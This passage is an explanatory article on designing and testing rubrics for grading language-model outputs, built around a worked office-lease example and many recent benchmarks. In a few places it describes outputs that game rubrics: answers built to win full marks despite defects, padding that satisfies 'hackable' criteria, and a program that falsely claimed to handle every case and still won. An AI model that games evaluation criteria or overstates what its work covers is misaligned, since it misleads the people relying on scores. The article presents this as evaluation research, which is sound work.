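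The first draft of a rubric will probably change, so the developer should plan at least a second session with the expert. After each change, someone must regrade the earlier outputs it affects, because their verdicts reflect the old standard. Graders' standards can also shift between sessions even when the rubric stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for this with control items. The same people rated research ideas in two waves, with some ideas repeated as controls. If a person gave a control idea 6 the first time and 5 the second, the correction would add 1 to that person's later ratings. A developer can do something similar by mixing a few old outputs into each new batch.

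### From reasons to criteria

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts five rules. Each criterion should be correct, check only one thing, have a true-or-false answer on which most readers would agree, and contain everything a grader needs to apply it. The list as a whole should cover every aspect of a perfect answer without counting anything twice. To see how a draft can break these rules, suppose that a company wants to score answers to this prompt:

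"Our office lease lets us leave on 15 June 2027 if the landlord receives written notice at least six months earlier and we have paid all rent due by the day we leave. We are withholding £12,000 of rent because of a dispute about repairs. Tell our finance director in under 200 words what we must do to leave."

A property lawyer writes a first draft from experience.

| First draft | Weight |
|---|---|
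| The note gives 15 June 2027 as the leaving date. | +3 |
| The note says that the notice must be in writing and reach the landlord by 15 December 2026. | +8 |
| The note deals properly with the disputed rent. | +8 |
| The note has fewer than 200 words. | +2 |
| The note cites a clause number that the prompt does not contain. | −6 |

She then reads two outputs. Note A tells the director to send written notice by 15 December 2026 to leave on 15 June 2027. It adds that the £12,000 is in dispute and that the company may want legal advice about it. Note B is 230 words long and gives the same leaving date, but says the written notice must arrive by 15 December and suggests a courier who records delivery. It also advises paying the £12,000 before 15 June and disputing it afterwards, because the company could lose its right to leave if the rent turns out to be due. The lawyer much prefers Note B.

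The draft rubric isn't ready, because graders could give the same note very different scores. A lenient grader could give Note A full marks (21 ÷ 21 = 1.00), since it mentions writing, the right dates and the dispute. Note B would score lower (19 ÷ 21 = 0.90) because it is too long. A strict grader would see that a letter sent on 15 December arrives too late and that "may want legal advice" doesn't solve the rent problem, and would give Note A only (3 + 2) ÷ 21 = 0.24.

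The two notes show three faults in the draft. "Deals properly" is vague, because the lawyer had a particular solution in mind and didn't write it down. The criterion about notice combines two requirements, the form of the notice and its arrival, and Note A gets only the form right. Finally, the draft gives no credit for proof of delivery, which was one of the lawyer's reasons for preferring Note B. She revises the list and shows it to a colleague, who points out another way to solve the rent problem.

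| Revised criterion | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The note gives 15 June 2027 as the leaving date. | +3 | None |
| The note says that the notice must be in writing. | +3 | Split from the bundled criterion |
| The note says that the notice must reach the landlord by 15 December 2026. | +8 | Split from the bundled criterion |
| The note advises paying the £12,000 by 15 June 2027, or getting the landlord's written agreement that the dispute will not affect the right to leave. | +8 | Replaces "deals properly"; the colleague suggested the alternative |
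| The note recommends a delivery method that gives proof of the date of receipt. | +4 | New |
| The note has fewer than 200 words. | +2 | None |
| The note cites a clause number that the prompt does not contain. | −6 | None |

Note A now scores 8 ÷ 28 = 0.29 and Note B scores 26 ÷ 28 = 0.93, and two graders have much less to disagree about. The rent criterion contains an "or" but still checks one thing, because either option removes the same risk.

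Bundling several requirements into one criterion is easy to miss. In a sample rubric from Akyürek and colleagues about a bank that must keep enough liquid assets during a crisis, one criterion awards 10 points to an answer that states all four listed steps. An answer that states only three gets none of those points.

Some judgments are hard to write as criteria. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found it hardest to write criteria for how a note records treatment plans, who said what, and the patient's emotions. For such qualities, an overall grade or a pairwise comparison is often better than a substitute chosen because it is easy to check, such as whether the note contains the word "anxious".

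### Weights, review and freezing

To test a set of weights, the expert can imagine an output that fails only one criterion. A note that gets everything right except the arrival date scores 20 ÷ 28 = 0.71, a high score for advice that could leave the company stuck with its office. Even if the date were worth 20 points, the note would score 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50. If a single error makes an output useless, the developer should make that criterion mandatory or report it separately. *KWBench* has a mandatory level for this purpose, which must include the insight the task depends on. Northeastern University also warns against basing points on how easy something is to grade, which tends to give word counts and formatting too much weight.

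The second expert should receive the prompt and the rubric without the first expert's explanations, because later graders won't have them either. The second expert should also grade a few outputs with the rubric, because people who are only asked whether a rubric looks sensible tend to say yes. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model first flags possible faults, such as a criterion that bundles two claims. An expert then decides whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion, and an independent reviewer repeats the check. The rubrics typically took two or three rounds to settle.

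Reviewers usually find plenty to change. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts from eight professional fields examined 32,274 draft criteria and made 3,842 recommendations (about 12 per 100 criteria) to edit, remove, merge or split them. They checked, among other things, whether a grader could find the evidence for a verdict and whether the rubric allowed for other valid solutions. If a reviewer approves hundreds of criteria without comment, the review was probably too quick. Spot checks are a cheap safeguard against this. In *Xpertbench* (2026), experts start from drafts by language models, at least one other expert reviews each rubric, and senior experts recheck about 30% of the tasks.

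When two experts reach different verdicts, each should point to the words that led to theirs. Often they have read the criterion differently, and rewording it solves the problem. If they disagree about good practice, the developer can write the rubric to accept either view or narrow the task to avoid the question. If neither works, deleting the criterion is better than letting the more senior expert decide, which would lead the judge to mark down answers that many professionals consider correct.

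The developer then freezes the rubric as a numbered version and runs acceptance tests before relying on it. A later edit creates a new version, and the earlier review doesn't cover what changed. *OfficeTown*, for example, reports that its team adapted tasks and rubrics after the experts had seen them, and that this did not count as another round of human review.

### Large sets in medicine, law and finance

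HealthBench has too many rubrics for one small group to write and discuss. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *ClinConsensus* has exactly 30 criteria for each case. A fixed number makes cases easier to compare, but it may lead experts to add unnecessary criteria to simple cases or omit useful ones from complicated cases.

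*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians, from a group of 186, judged whether a response met a criterion. The cases involve only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, with rates ranging from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context.

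The physicians judged that a criterion was met 77% of the time, so their 77.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36, compared with 0.59 for the experts on PRBench. The gap may have many causes, since the samples and fields differ. One may be that PRBench's criteria were easier to apply because experts wrote them for the task at hand.

Sometimes experts disagree because the conversation is unclear. In HealthBench's Consensus subset, physicians validated labels for each conversation, including whether it gives enough context. Labels like these can help a developer decide whether to rewrite the criterion or the prompt.

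For PRBench, 182 professionals in law and finance wrote both the questions and the 19,356 criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a professional qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. They based the questions on their own work and on what clients ask them. In about 30% of cases, the expert had a multi-turn conversation with an open model, then wrote a rubric for the final response. A second expert reviewed and edited the work and sent feedback to the first. Software checked whether each criterion followed the writing rules, and reviewers read a random sample.

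At the end, independent experts marked "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion, according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed with 93.9%. A typical PRBench rubric has 16 or 17 criteria, so about one per rubric was still disputed after review. The check covered only criteria already in the rubric, so it can't show how often an important one was missing, as proof of delivery was in the lease example. Missing criteria are also harder to notice.

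### A tree of criteria for a research paper

Some large tasks need many more than 20 criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code, running the experiments and matching the results. Its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another.

Each rubric is a tree. The top item is the statement that the system has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The writer divides this into separate contributions, then divides each contribution into parts, and continues until an expert who knows the paper could check a single item in less than 15 minutes. The judge gives yes/no verdicts only on these final items. Every other item gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose one contribution has 3 of the 5 points of weight at its level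 and divides into four equal checks. Each check is then worth 3/5 × 1/4 = 15% of the final score. If the writer later splits one of those checks into ten, the contribution still counts for 60%. In an ordinary list, adding detail about a topic also adds weight to it unless someone adjusts the numbers.

The final items cover whether the code looks right, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. A system that writes correct code but fails to run it therefore gets partial credit.

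Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's original authors then checked it under a formal agreement and answered questions about anything the paper had left unclear. Starace and colleagues put the answers in an addendum, which the AI systems also receive. They had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Each rubric and addendum took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. The team found it hard to train other people to write equally good rubrics, and the models they tried in early 2025 couldn't produce reliable ones alone. Involving the original authors makes the rubrics more accurate, but Starace and colleagues say that many different rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid.

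Grading by hand also took tens of hours per submission, so the team built an automatic judge. It grades each final item separately, using the paper and the relevant files, and processes about 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per submission. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, grading a submission cost about $66 at March 2025 prices, or roughly 16 cents per item. The team estimated that an expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour.

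PaperBench compared the verdicts of several model judges with human verdicts on five partial replications, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false passes and false failures. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, while GPT-4o mini cost $8 and scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 for random guessing.

A reduced version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code and costs about $10 per submission. Its scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of the full benchmark, so it works better as a rough first check than as a substitute. Writing fewer criteria may be a more promising way to save money. Starace and colleagues suggest that a more reliable judge could work with a coarser rubric, which would reduce the experts' work and the cost of grading, but they have not tested this.

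## Generating rubrics with language models

Experts spent many tens of hours on each PaperBench rubric. That much work is impractical for thousands of training prompts, so developers often have a language model write the criteria instead. The quality of those criteria depends heavily on what material the developer gives the model and whether they test the draft against real outputs.

### What the generator sees

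The cheapest method is to give the model only the prompt and ask for criteria. This works best for requirements that the prompt states. For the office lease prompt, a model will easily produce a criterion about the 200-word limit but may omit one about proof of delivery. It may also turn an unrealistic request into a criterion. One prompt in *RubricBench* asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the format used by MongoDB, another database, in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human annotators required an answer to admit this, but a generated rubric called for particular software libraries and treated full coverage as mandatory. With that rubric, the judge preferred a program that falsely claimed to handle everything over an honest partial one.

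A reference answer supplies facts that the prompt leaves out. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator an original spreadsheet and the changes that turn it into the correct one. The generator can then write criteria that require exact values, but it will also copy any mistakes in the reference.

In contrastive generation, a model compares a better and a worse output for the same prompt and writes criteria that explain the difference. *OpenRubrics* (2025) does this for pairs with a known preference. It keeps a rubric only if judging with it reproduces that preference, then uses the remaining rubrics to train a rubric generator and a judge. This check removes rubrics that favor the wrong output, but not those that favor the right output for a bad reason. If the preferred answers are usually longer, a criterion that rewards length will pass.

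The generator can also retrieve relevant material. *RubricRAG* (2026) looks up rubrics for similar prompts and gives them to the model as examples. With these examples, the model wrote criteria closer to human ones than it did without them, and the resulting scores tracked those from human rubrics more closely, though the human rubrics remained better. Retrieving documents is more useful when correctness depends on outside facts, such as how a piece of software behaves.

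None of these methods fully makes up for a vague prompt. If the prompt is only "write a note about our lease", a model-written rubric can cover little more than clarity and good organisation. *QUBRIC* (2026) argues that the structure of a prompt limits the quality of its rubric, so it rewrites the two together. It turns each prompt into a concrete scenario built around key points, which allows criteria about the reasoning itself. When the prompts were only narrowed, the rubrics collapsed into checks on whether the model refused to answer. Training on the rewritten prompts and rubrics raised scores by 5.5 points on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, and by an average of 6.3 points on three reasoning benchmarks outside the training data. Controlled comparisons suggest that neither narrower prompts nor rubric training alone explains the gain. But models both wrote and applied the rubrics,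 and people checked only 100 verdicts, so errors that the models share may have affected the results.

Rewriting a vague prompt isn't always right, because real users send vague prompts. In one RubricBench prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer that had assumed 3%. A developer who wants to know how a model handles vague requests should keep the prompt as it is and write precise criteria.

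### Splitting and filtering coarse criteria

Generated criteria are often so broad that nearly every output meets them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, divide such criteria until they separate outputs. Their method works as follows:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample outputs, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a first list of criteria.
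2. If more than two of the eight outputs meet a criterion, the model proposes narrower ones.
3. A filter drops any criterion that favours outputs from Llama 3 8B, a small model, over outputs from GPT-4o. A language model also drops criteria that overlap with existing ones.
4. The splitting and filtering repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, after which a formula sets the weights.

In the lease example, all eight notes would probably meet the criterion "The note explains how to end the lease." The model might then propose separate criteria for written notice, the deadline and the disputed rent. If all eight notes mention written notice, the model will try to split that criterion again, and the overlap filter should reject suggestions that add nothing. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

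More criteria help only if they add new information. Suppose that each of m equally weighted criteria favours the better output by μ on average, with a random error of variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Shen and colleagues show that

probability of choosing the worse output ≤ exp(−mμ² ÷ (2σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), doubling the number of criteria squares the bound, so a bound of 0.3 falls to 0.09. If ρ = 0.5, ten criteria are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones and 20 are equivalent to 1.9. Adding more criteria never raises this above 2.

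The weights reduce the double counting that remains. They are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The weights are then in the ratio 0.73 : 0.73 : 1, so the overlapping pair counts about 1.45 times as much as the third criterion instead of twice as much. The developer can estimate Σ from scored outputs without collecting human preferences.

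Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers from PPE. The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better answer.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Generated from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Generated from the prompt and sample outputs | 66.8% | 64.7% |
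| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, covariance weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o was a worse judge with rubrics generated from the prompt alone than with no rubric. With those rubrics, it chose correctly 42.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing, possibly because of ties. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each JudgeBench pair, so they are probably similar, and a criterion such as "The answer explains its reasoning" would be true of both. An answer wins only if its total score is higher, so a tie may count as a wrong choice.

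The source of the sample outputs mattered more than the weights. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, and to 60.3% when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefited from seeing different styles of reasoning. But JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini, the stronger model, probably supplied some that GPT-4o couldn't work out. Tasks without a single right answer, such as writing emails, may therefore benefit less from a stronger model's samples.

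The filter that treats the stronger model's responses as better can also remove useful criteria. For example, it may delete the criterion about the word limit if Llama writes shorter notes than GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues recommend turning the filter off where people might prefer caution, brevity or a refusal.

### Repairing a rubric against attempted solutions

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that nobody can find all the faults in a rubric by reading it. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed. One attempt uses formulas, another pastes in fixed numbers, and a third uses formulas but restyles a heading on another sheet. The first two get the same score, although the pasted numbers won't update when someone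 edits the data. The third attempt's score depends on whether the judge counts restyling a heading as a change to the sheet.

RubricCraft automates this comparison. Solver models first attempt the task, ideally in different ways. A grader then judges every attempt on every criterion and cites evidence from the file. An analyser looks for unfair criteria that good attempts fail, differences between attempts that no criterion covers, criteria on which every attempt gets the same verdict, and criteria that can't be judged from the evidence. It doesn't automatically reject a criterion that every attempt meets, because that criterion may catch a future mistake. A fixer then rewrites, adds, merges or deletes criteria while keeping the total points fixed, and the grader and analyser check the result. RubricCraft freezes an accepted rubric, so the developer pays to build it once and each later evaluation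 needs only a single grading pass.

On SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, building the rubrics took an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens per task. Of the 302 completed rubrics, 244 passed without repair. The baseline was a "naive" rubric that the same model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted 259 tasks, and one judge applied both rubrics to every output.

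Hasanbeig and colleagues call an output wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells match the reference. Of 312 wrong outputs, the RubricCraft rubrics passed 92 (29.5%) and the naive rubrics passed 133 (42.6%). Although stricter on wrong outputs, the RubricCraft rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own checker accepts, while the naive rubrics failed 2.6%. The naive rubrics were almost five times as long and covered more of the required corrections (57% against 46%), but 14.0% of their criteria contradicted the expected values, compared with 2.6% for RubricCraft.

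Repair didn't cause the improvement, at least in this run, which used a single attempt per task. The unrepaired first drafts passed 32.7% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong outputs, and the repaired versions passed between 29.5% and 35.2% in three gradings. The first drafts already had two advantages over the naive rubrics, a detailed prompt for writing checklists and the reference spreadsheet.

Repair looked more useful with attempts from all three models. It changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that RubricCraft had accepted after seeing a single attempt. AI reviewers audited 19 of those 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also found that the reference answer was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. The error rate across the whole benchmark is presumably much lower, because these were tasks in which the attempts had exposed a problem. But agreement among models doesn't prove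 that the reference is wrong, and some harmful changes made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. When several strong models disagree with a reference, an expert should decide whether the reference is correct.

### Attacks, unnecessary criteria and debates

Ordinary attempts at a task may not expose every weakness in a rubric, especially one that a model will later train against. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia still gets full marks. If a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric. They keep the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact. The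 cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, these rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model looked for weaknesses in the rubric without writing answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

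In the same experiment, the splitting method of Shen and colleagues averaged 72.1% with equal weights. It did better than rubrics generated from the prompt alone in all four JudgeBench subjects, but worse on safety, where its accuracy was 80.9% compared with 89.9%. The filter that favors the stronger model may be the cause, since Shen and colleagues recommend switching it off for refusals, among other cases.

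If every attack adds a criterion, a rubric can fill up with requirements that don't matter. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test whether a proposed criterion matters by having a model write the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edit the answer to meet it. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, they reject the criterion. For example, a criterion that requires two separate steps to show that 29 is the only prime among 21, 27 and 29 is unnecessary, because a model can show it in one step by noting that the other two are divisible by 3. They also run the reverse test, editing a good answer so that it no longer meets the criterion.

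The same paper shows that a model can tell little about a rubric's quality from its text. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked two models to pick the better version. The models were right 15% to 72% of the time when they read the rubrics, depending on the model and the benchmark, and 65% to 91% of the time when they compared answers written to fit each rubric.

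*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate to review generated rubrics for software documentation. A research model first studies a change to the software and works out what users need to know. Another step compares anonymous attempts at the documentation side by side, much as RubricCraft does. A difference between attempts only raises a question, which the model writing the rubric must answer from evidence. An auditor model from a different family then challenges the criteria. The two models exchange arguments (28 messages in one debate) and revise or remove any criterion they can't justify, until the auditor accepts the rubric or the debate reaches its limit.

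Liu and colleagues then compared the rubrics for 21 tasks with criteria that the software's maintainers had supplied independently. The rubrics covered 89.2% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by priority. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how many of the rubrics' extra criteria the maintainers would have rejected. The researchers also compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts, and the two matched on 310 of 330 criteria. One of the researchers had settled disagreements in the human verdicts after review, so this figure may somewhat overstate the judge's agreement with people.

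### How generated rubrics compare with human ones

RubricBench provides the strongest evidence against generated rubrics. Seven judge models chose between two responses in each of 1,147 pairs. Their average accuracy was 50% at first, without a rubric, then 56% with a rubric they had generated from the prompt, and finally 83% with a human one. The 27% advantage that the paper reports for human rubrics over generated ones is in percentage points, and the relative increase is almost half. The advantage ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points across the judges and averaged about 26.

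Using more compute didn't close the gap between generated and human rubrics, as accuracy hardly changed when models generated up to 32 rubrics per prompt or refined one repeatedly. With only two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was 75.4% accurate, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it generated itself. The generated rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. More than half of the generated criteria matched no human one, though some of these may have been reasonable.

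Like the models, the annotators worked from the prompt alone, but each human rubric combined the work of two annotators and a senior reviewer. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the researchers selected them for features such as a worse response that was longer or better formatted, or repeated errors in judge models' reasoning. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

Repaired rubrics do better in other studies largely because the repair uses new evidence. A RubricBench model that refined its rubric had nothing to test it on, whereas Shen and colleagues, RubricCraft and RubricArmor all check criteria against outputs. Many tasks in those three studies also have checkable answers, which a reference or a strong model can supply, while RubricBench includes more cases in which annotators had to infer what the user needed. The three studies also report improvements over weaker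 generated rubrics or no rubric, and a rubric can pass far fewer wrong spreadsheets than a naive one but still be worse than an expert's.

Human-written rubrics don't always perform best, however. For research questions, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics from its automated method with human-written rubrics and rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge. The automated method's rubrics won 70% of their head-to-head comparisons, the model's won 40% and the human-written ones won 28%. This is a single comparison by the method's developers, but *JudgmentBench* also found that expert rubrics can be poor at distinguishing between answers.

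The length of a generated rubric is a poor guide to how many criteria the task needs. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that the average length of expert rubrics ranged from 7.4 to 30.5 criteria across four benchmarks, while one generator's averages ranged only from 19.5 to 22.1. On PRBench, where experts wrote an average of 16.6 criteria, six generators averaged from 9.3 to 38.8.

Generated rubrics also depend on the model that writes them. In the GER-Eval study, Siro and colleagues (2026) had five models write rubrics for conversations and for summaries of biomedical text. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that agreement between model families in that study was 0.7 to 0.8 for conversations but below 0.2 for biomedical summaries. These figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none.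 One explanation is that models apply different standards of quality in specialist fields. A developer who changes the generator halfway through a project may therefore change what the scores mean.

How much these differences matter depends on how the rubric is used. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, edited responses to make them better or worse according to one rubric, then scored them with another. Edits that lowered the score on either the generated or the expert rubric also lowered it on the other, but edits that raised the score on one didn't reliably raise it on the other. A generated rubric may therefore be good enough for detecting that a model has got worse, but a rising score is much weaker evidence of improvement. This is a serious limitation when the score is a training reward.

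### Dividing the work between models and experts

For most projects, it is probably best to have models draft and test the criteria while an expert decides which ones matter. The expert should still start by listing what matters, as when writing a rubric by hand. If they read the model's draft first, they may accept how it frames the task and overlook what it left out.

The model then drafts a rubric from the prompt, any reference or source documents, and outputs from strong models in at least two families. It can also split broad criteria, remove duplicates and write bad answers designed to earn full marks. This work is tedious for a person and doesn't require the model to have good judgment about the profession.

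The expert then compares the draft with their own list and adds what is missing. They settle any conflict between the reference and the attempted solutions, delete unnecessary criteria, and set the weights. They should see scored outputs alongside the rubric, because a harmful criterion can look sensible when read on its own. In the lease example, a model could produce the criteria about dates and length, but the lawyer would need to check its advice on the disputed rent.

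An expert can't review every rubric in a large training set, so the developer has to choose where to use the expert's time. Routine prompts with explicit requirements need only spot checks, but safety prompts deserve much more attention. On RubricBench's safety prompts, judges chose the better response only 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics, largely because the generated rubrics often lacked criteria that reward an appropriate refusal.

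## Testing a rubric before relying on it

When a good output gets a low score, a criterion may require the wrong thing or the judge may have misread the output. Fixing one problem won't fix the other, so developers should test the criteria and the judge separately. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. They had people check whether the rubrics were adequate and whether the judge agreed with human graders.

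An expert can grade a few outputs by hand with the rubric to find out whether the rubric or the judge is at fault. If the expert's verdicts give a higher score to the output the expert considers worse, the criteria or the weights are wrong. If the expert's verdicts produce the right order and the judge's don't, the judge is at fault. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers applied the rubrics themselves and still couldn't separate excellent answers from intermediate ones, so a more accurate judge was unlikely to help.

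### Faults in the criteria

The most systematic list of rubric faults is RIFT, the RubrIc Failure Taxonomy, which researchers at Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin built from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Three experts wrote open-ended critiques, and a language model proposed categories from them. The experts then revised the categories and applied them to more rubrics until they found no new kinds of fault.

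The original version has eight faults, which Chen and colleagues sort into three groups. Reliability faults lead two careful graders to different verdicts. Content validity faults mean the rubric measures the wrong things or leaves something out. Consequential validity faults make the total score less useful, even if every criterion is clear. The table illustrates each fault with the note about the office lease.

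| Group | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | "The note is professional." |
| Reliability | Non-atomic (bundled) | "The note says that the notice must be in writing and arrive by 15 December 2026." |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | "The note gives the correct deadline", in a rubric that doesn't state the deadline |
| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | "The note recommends a courier", although registered post would also prove delivery |
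| Content validity | Missing criteria | Nothing in the rubric covers the disputed rent |
| Consequential validity | Hackable | "The note lists at least five risks", which a writer can satisfy with padding |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | A rubric made up of criteria such as "The note discusses the lease", which every note meets |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | One criterion asks for the leaving date and another asks when the company will leave |

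A reviewer who reads the criteria one at a time can spot the first four faults but will probably miss the others, which are visible only in the rubric as a whole.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, a later version of the RIFT paper, lists nine rubric faults. It separates misaligned criteria from rigid ones, drops low signal, and adds miscalibrated weighting, where too many points go to minor requirements. Its main text also sorts the faults into two groups, reliability and content validity, instead of three. Low signal is still worth checking for, since three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria in *JudgmentBench* were ties.

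The Guide tests weights by asking a panel whether each criterion is essential and calculating

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If four of the five panel members vote a criterion essential, its ratio is 0.6, and if only two do, it is −0.2. If the weights are sensible, criteria with higher ratios should carry more points. Across 48 expert-written rubrics, the rank correlation between weights and ratios averaged only 0.195. In 10 of them it was negative, so the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. But GPT-5.5 played all five panel members, so the result may reflect the model's errors as well as the experts'. This is a good reason to review the weights, but not to overrule the experts who set them.

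The same paper also measures how much of its score an output keeps if it fails one essential criterion but meets every other criterion. Across the 60 expert rubrics it examined, the average was 95% when the failed criterion was the essential one that lowers the score least. This is another reason to make a criterion mandatory, instead of just giving it more points, if an output that fails it should fail overall.

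### Finding the faults

Language models are cheap but not very reliable reviewers of rubrics. The Guide tested Claude Opus 4.8 on clean rubrics and on copies with one type of fault introduced into half of the criteria. The model had to name the fault or say that there was none, and it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the clean rubrics as clean, and it did not correctly name the fault in any of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria. A statistical classifier was right 75.0% of the time on the damaged rubrics, but it used measured differences between each damaged rubric and its clean original, which a developer with a new rubric does not have.

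Models also disagree about a rubric's faults. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models look for RIFT faults in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with 1,135 criteria that physicians had written and vetted. One model labelled 11.4% of the criteria as bundled, and another labelled 29.6%. The share of conversations flagged for low signal ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. The average kappa between models was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault, but when the same models judged whether answers met the criteria, their kappas were between 0.74 and 0.88. Models that apply a rubric consistently may still be poor at finding its faults. Chen and colleagues cite a more encouraging result for RIFT's own automated checks, whose best F1 score against expert labels was 0.86. A developer can use the faults a model reports to decide where an expert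 should look, but the number of faults isn't a reliable measure of the rubric's quality.

*OfficeTown* used a model to check the draft rubrics for errors, overlaps, omissions and unsupported restrictions, and 71 experts recommended the 3,842 changes described earlier. The experts also rated the importance of criteria on four levels, from critical to optional. Reviewers can use these ratings to fix vague critical criteria before vague optional ones. The experts reviewed the tasks and rubrics but not the scoring of any model's work, so their approval of a rubric doesn't show that the judge would apply it correctly.

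A fault in a rubric doesn't always change the conclusion. To measure the effect of bundling, Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into equally weighted criteria and had the same judge regrade the same answers. For example, a 6-point criterion with three parts became three 2-point criteria. An answer that met two of the parts went from 0 to 4 points if the original criterion required all three, and from 6 to 4 if it required at least one.

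As expected, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores on the conversations that contained them by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the answers and the judge, and splitting the "all of" bundles raised scores on the conversations that contained them by about 19 points. Across the whole benchmark the two effects partly cancelled out, and scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The ranking of the six models didn't change. On a mental health benchmark, splitting raised most scores instead, because more than half of its "at least one" bundles were penalties.

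A developer who only wants to rank models can therefore tolerate some bundling, at least if the models are well separated, but one who has set a pass mark can't. Splitting a criterion isn't always an improvement, either. The rent criterion for the lease note accepts either payment or a written agreement with the landlord. If the developer split it into two criteria worth 4 points each, a note that recommended one good solution would lose half the points. Dixit and Hosseini also caution that the writer may have meant "at least one of".

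### The best-worst test

Even a rubric without obvious faults may fail to reflect the expert's preferences. One way to find out is to have an expert choose the best and worst of several outputs, then have the judge score both outputs several times. The developer accepts the rubric only if

lowest score of the preferred output > highest score of the rejected output

This rule comes from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, which used three scoring runs for each output.

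In the lease example, the lawyer preferred Note B, which explained how to deal with the disputed rent, to Note A, which only suggested getting legal advice. Suppose the judge scores each note three times with the first draft of the rubric and three times with the revised version.

| Rubric | Note B (preferred) | Note A (rejected) | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.24, 0.62, 1.00 | 0.90 < 1.00 | Fail |
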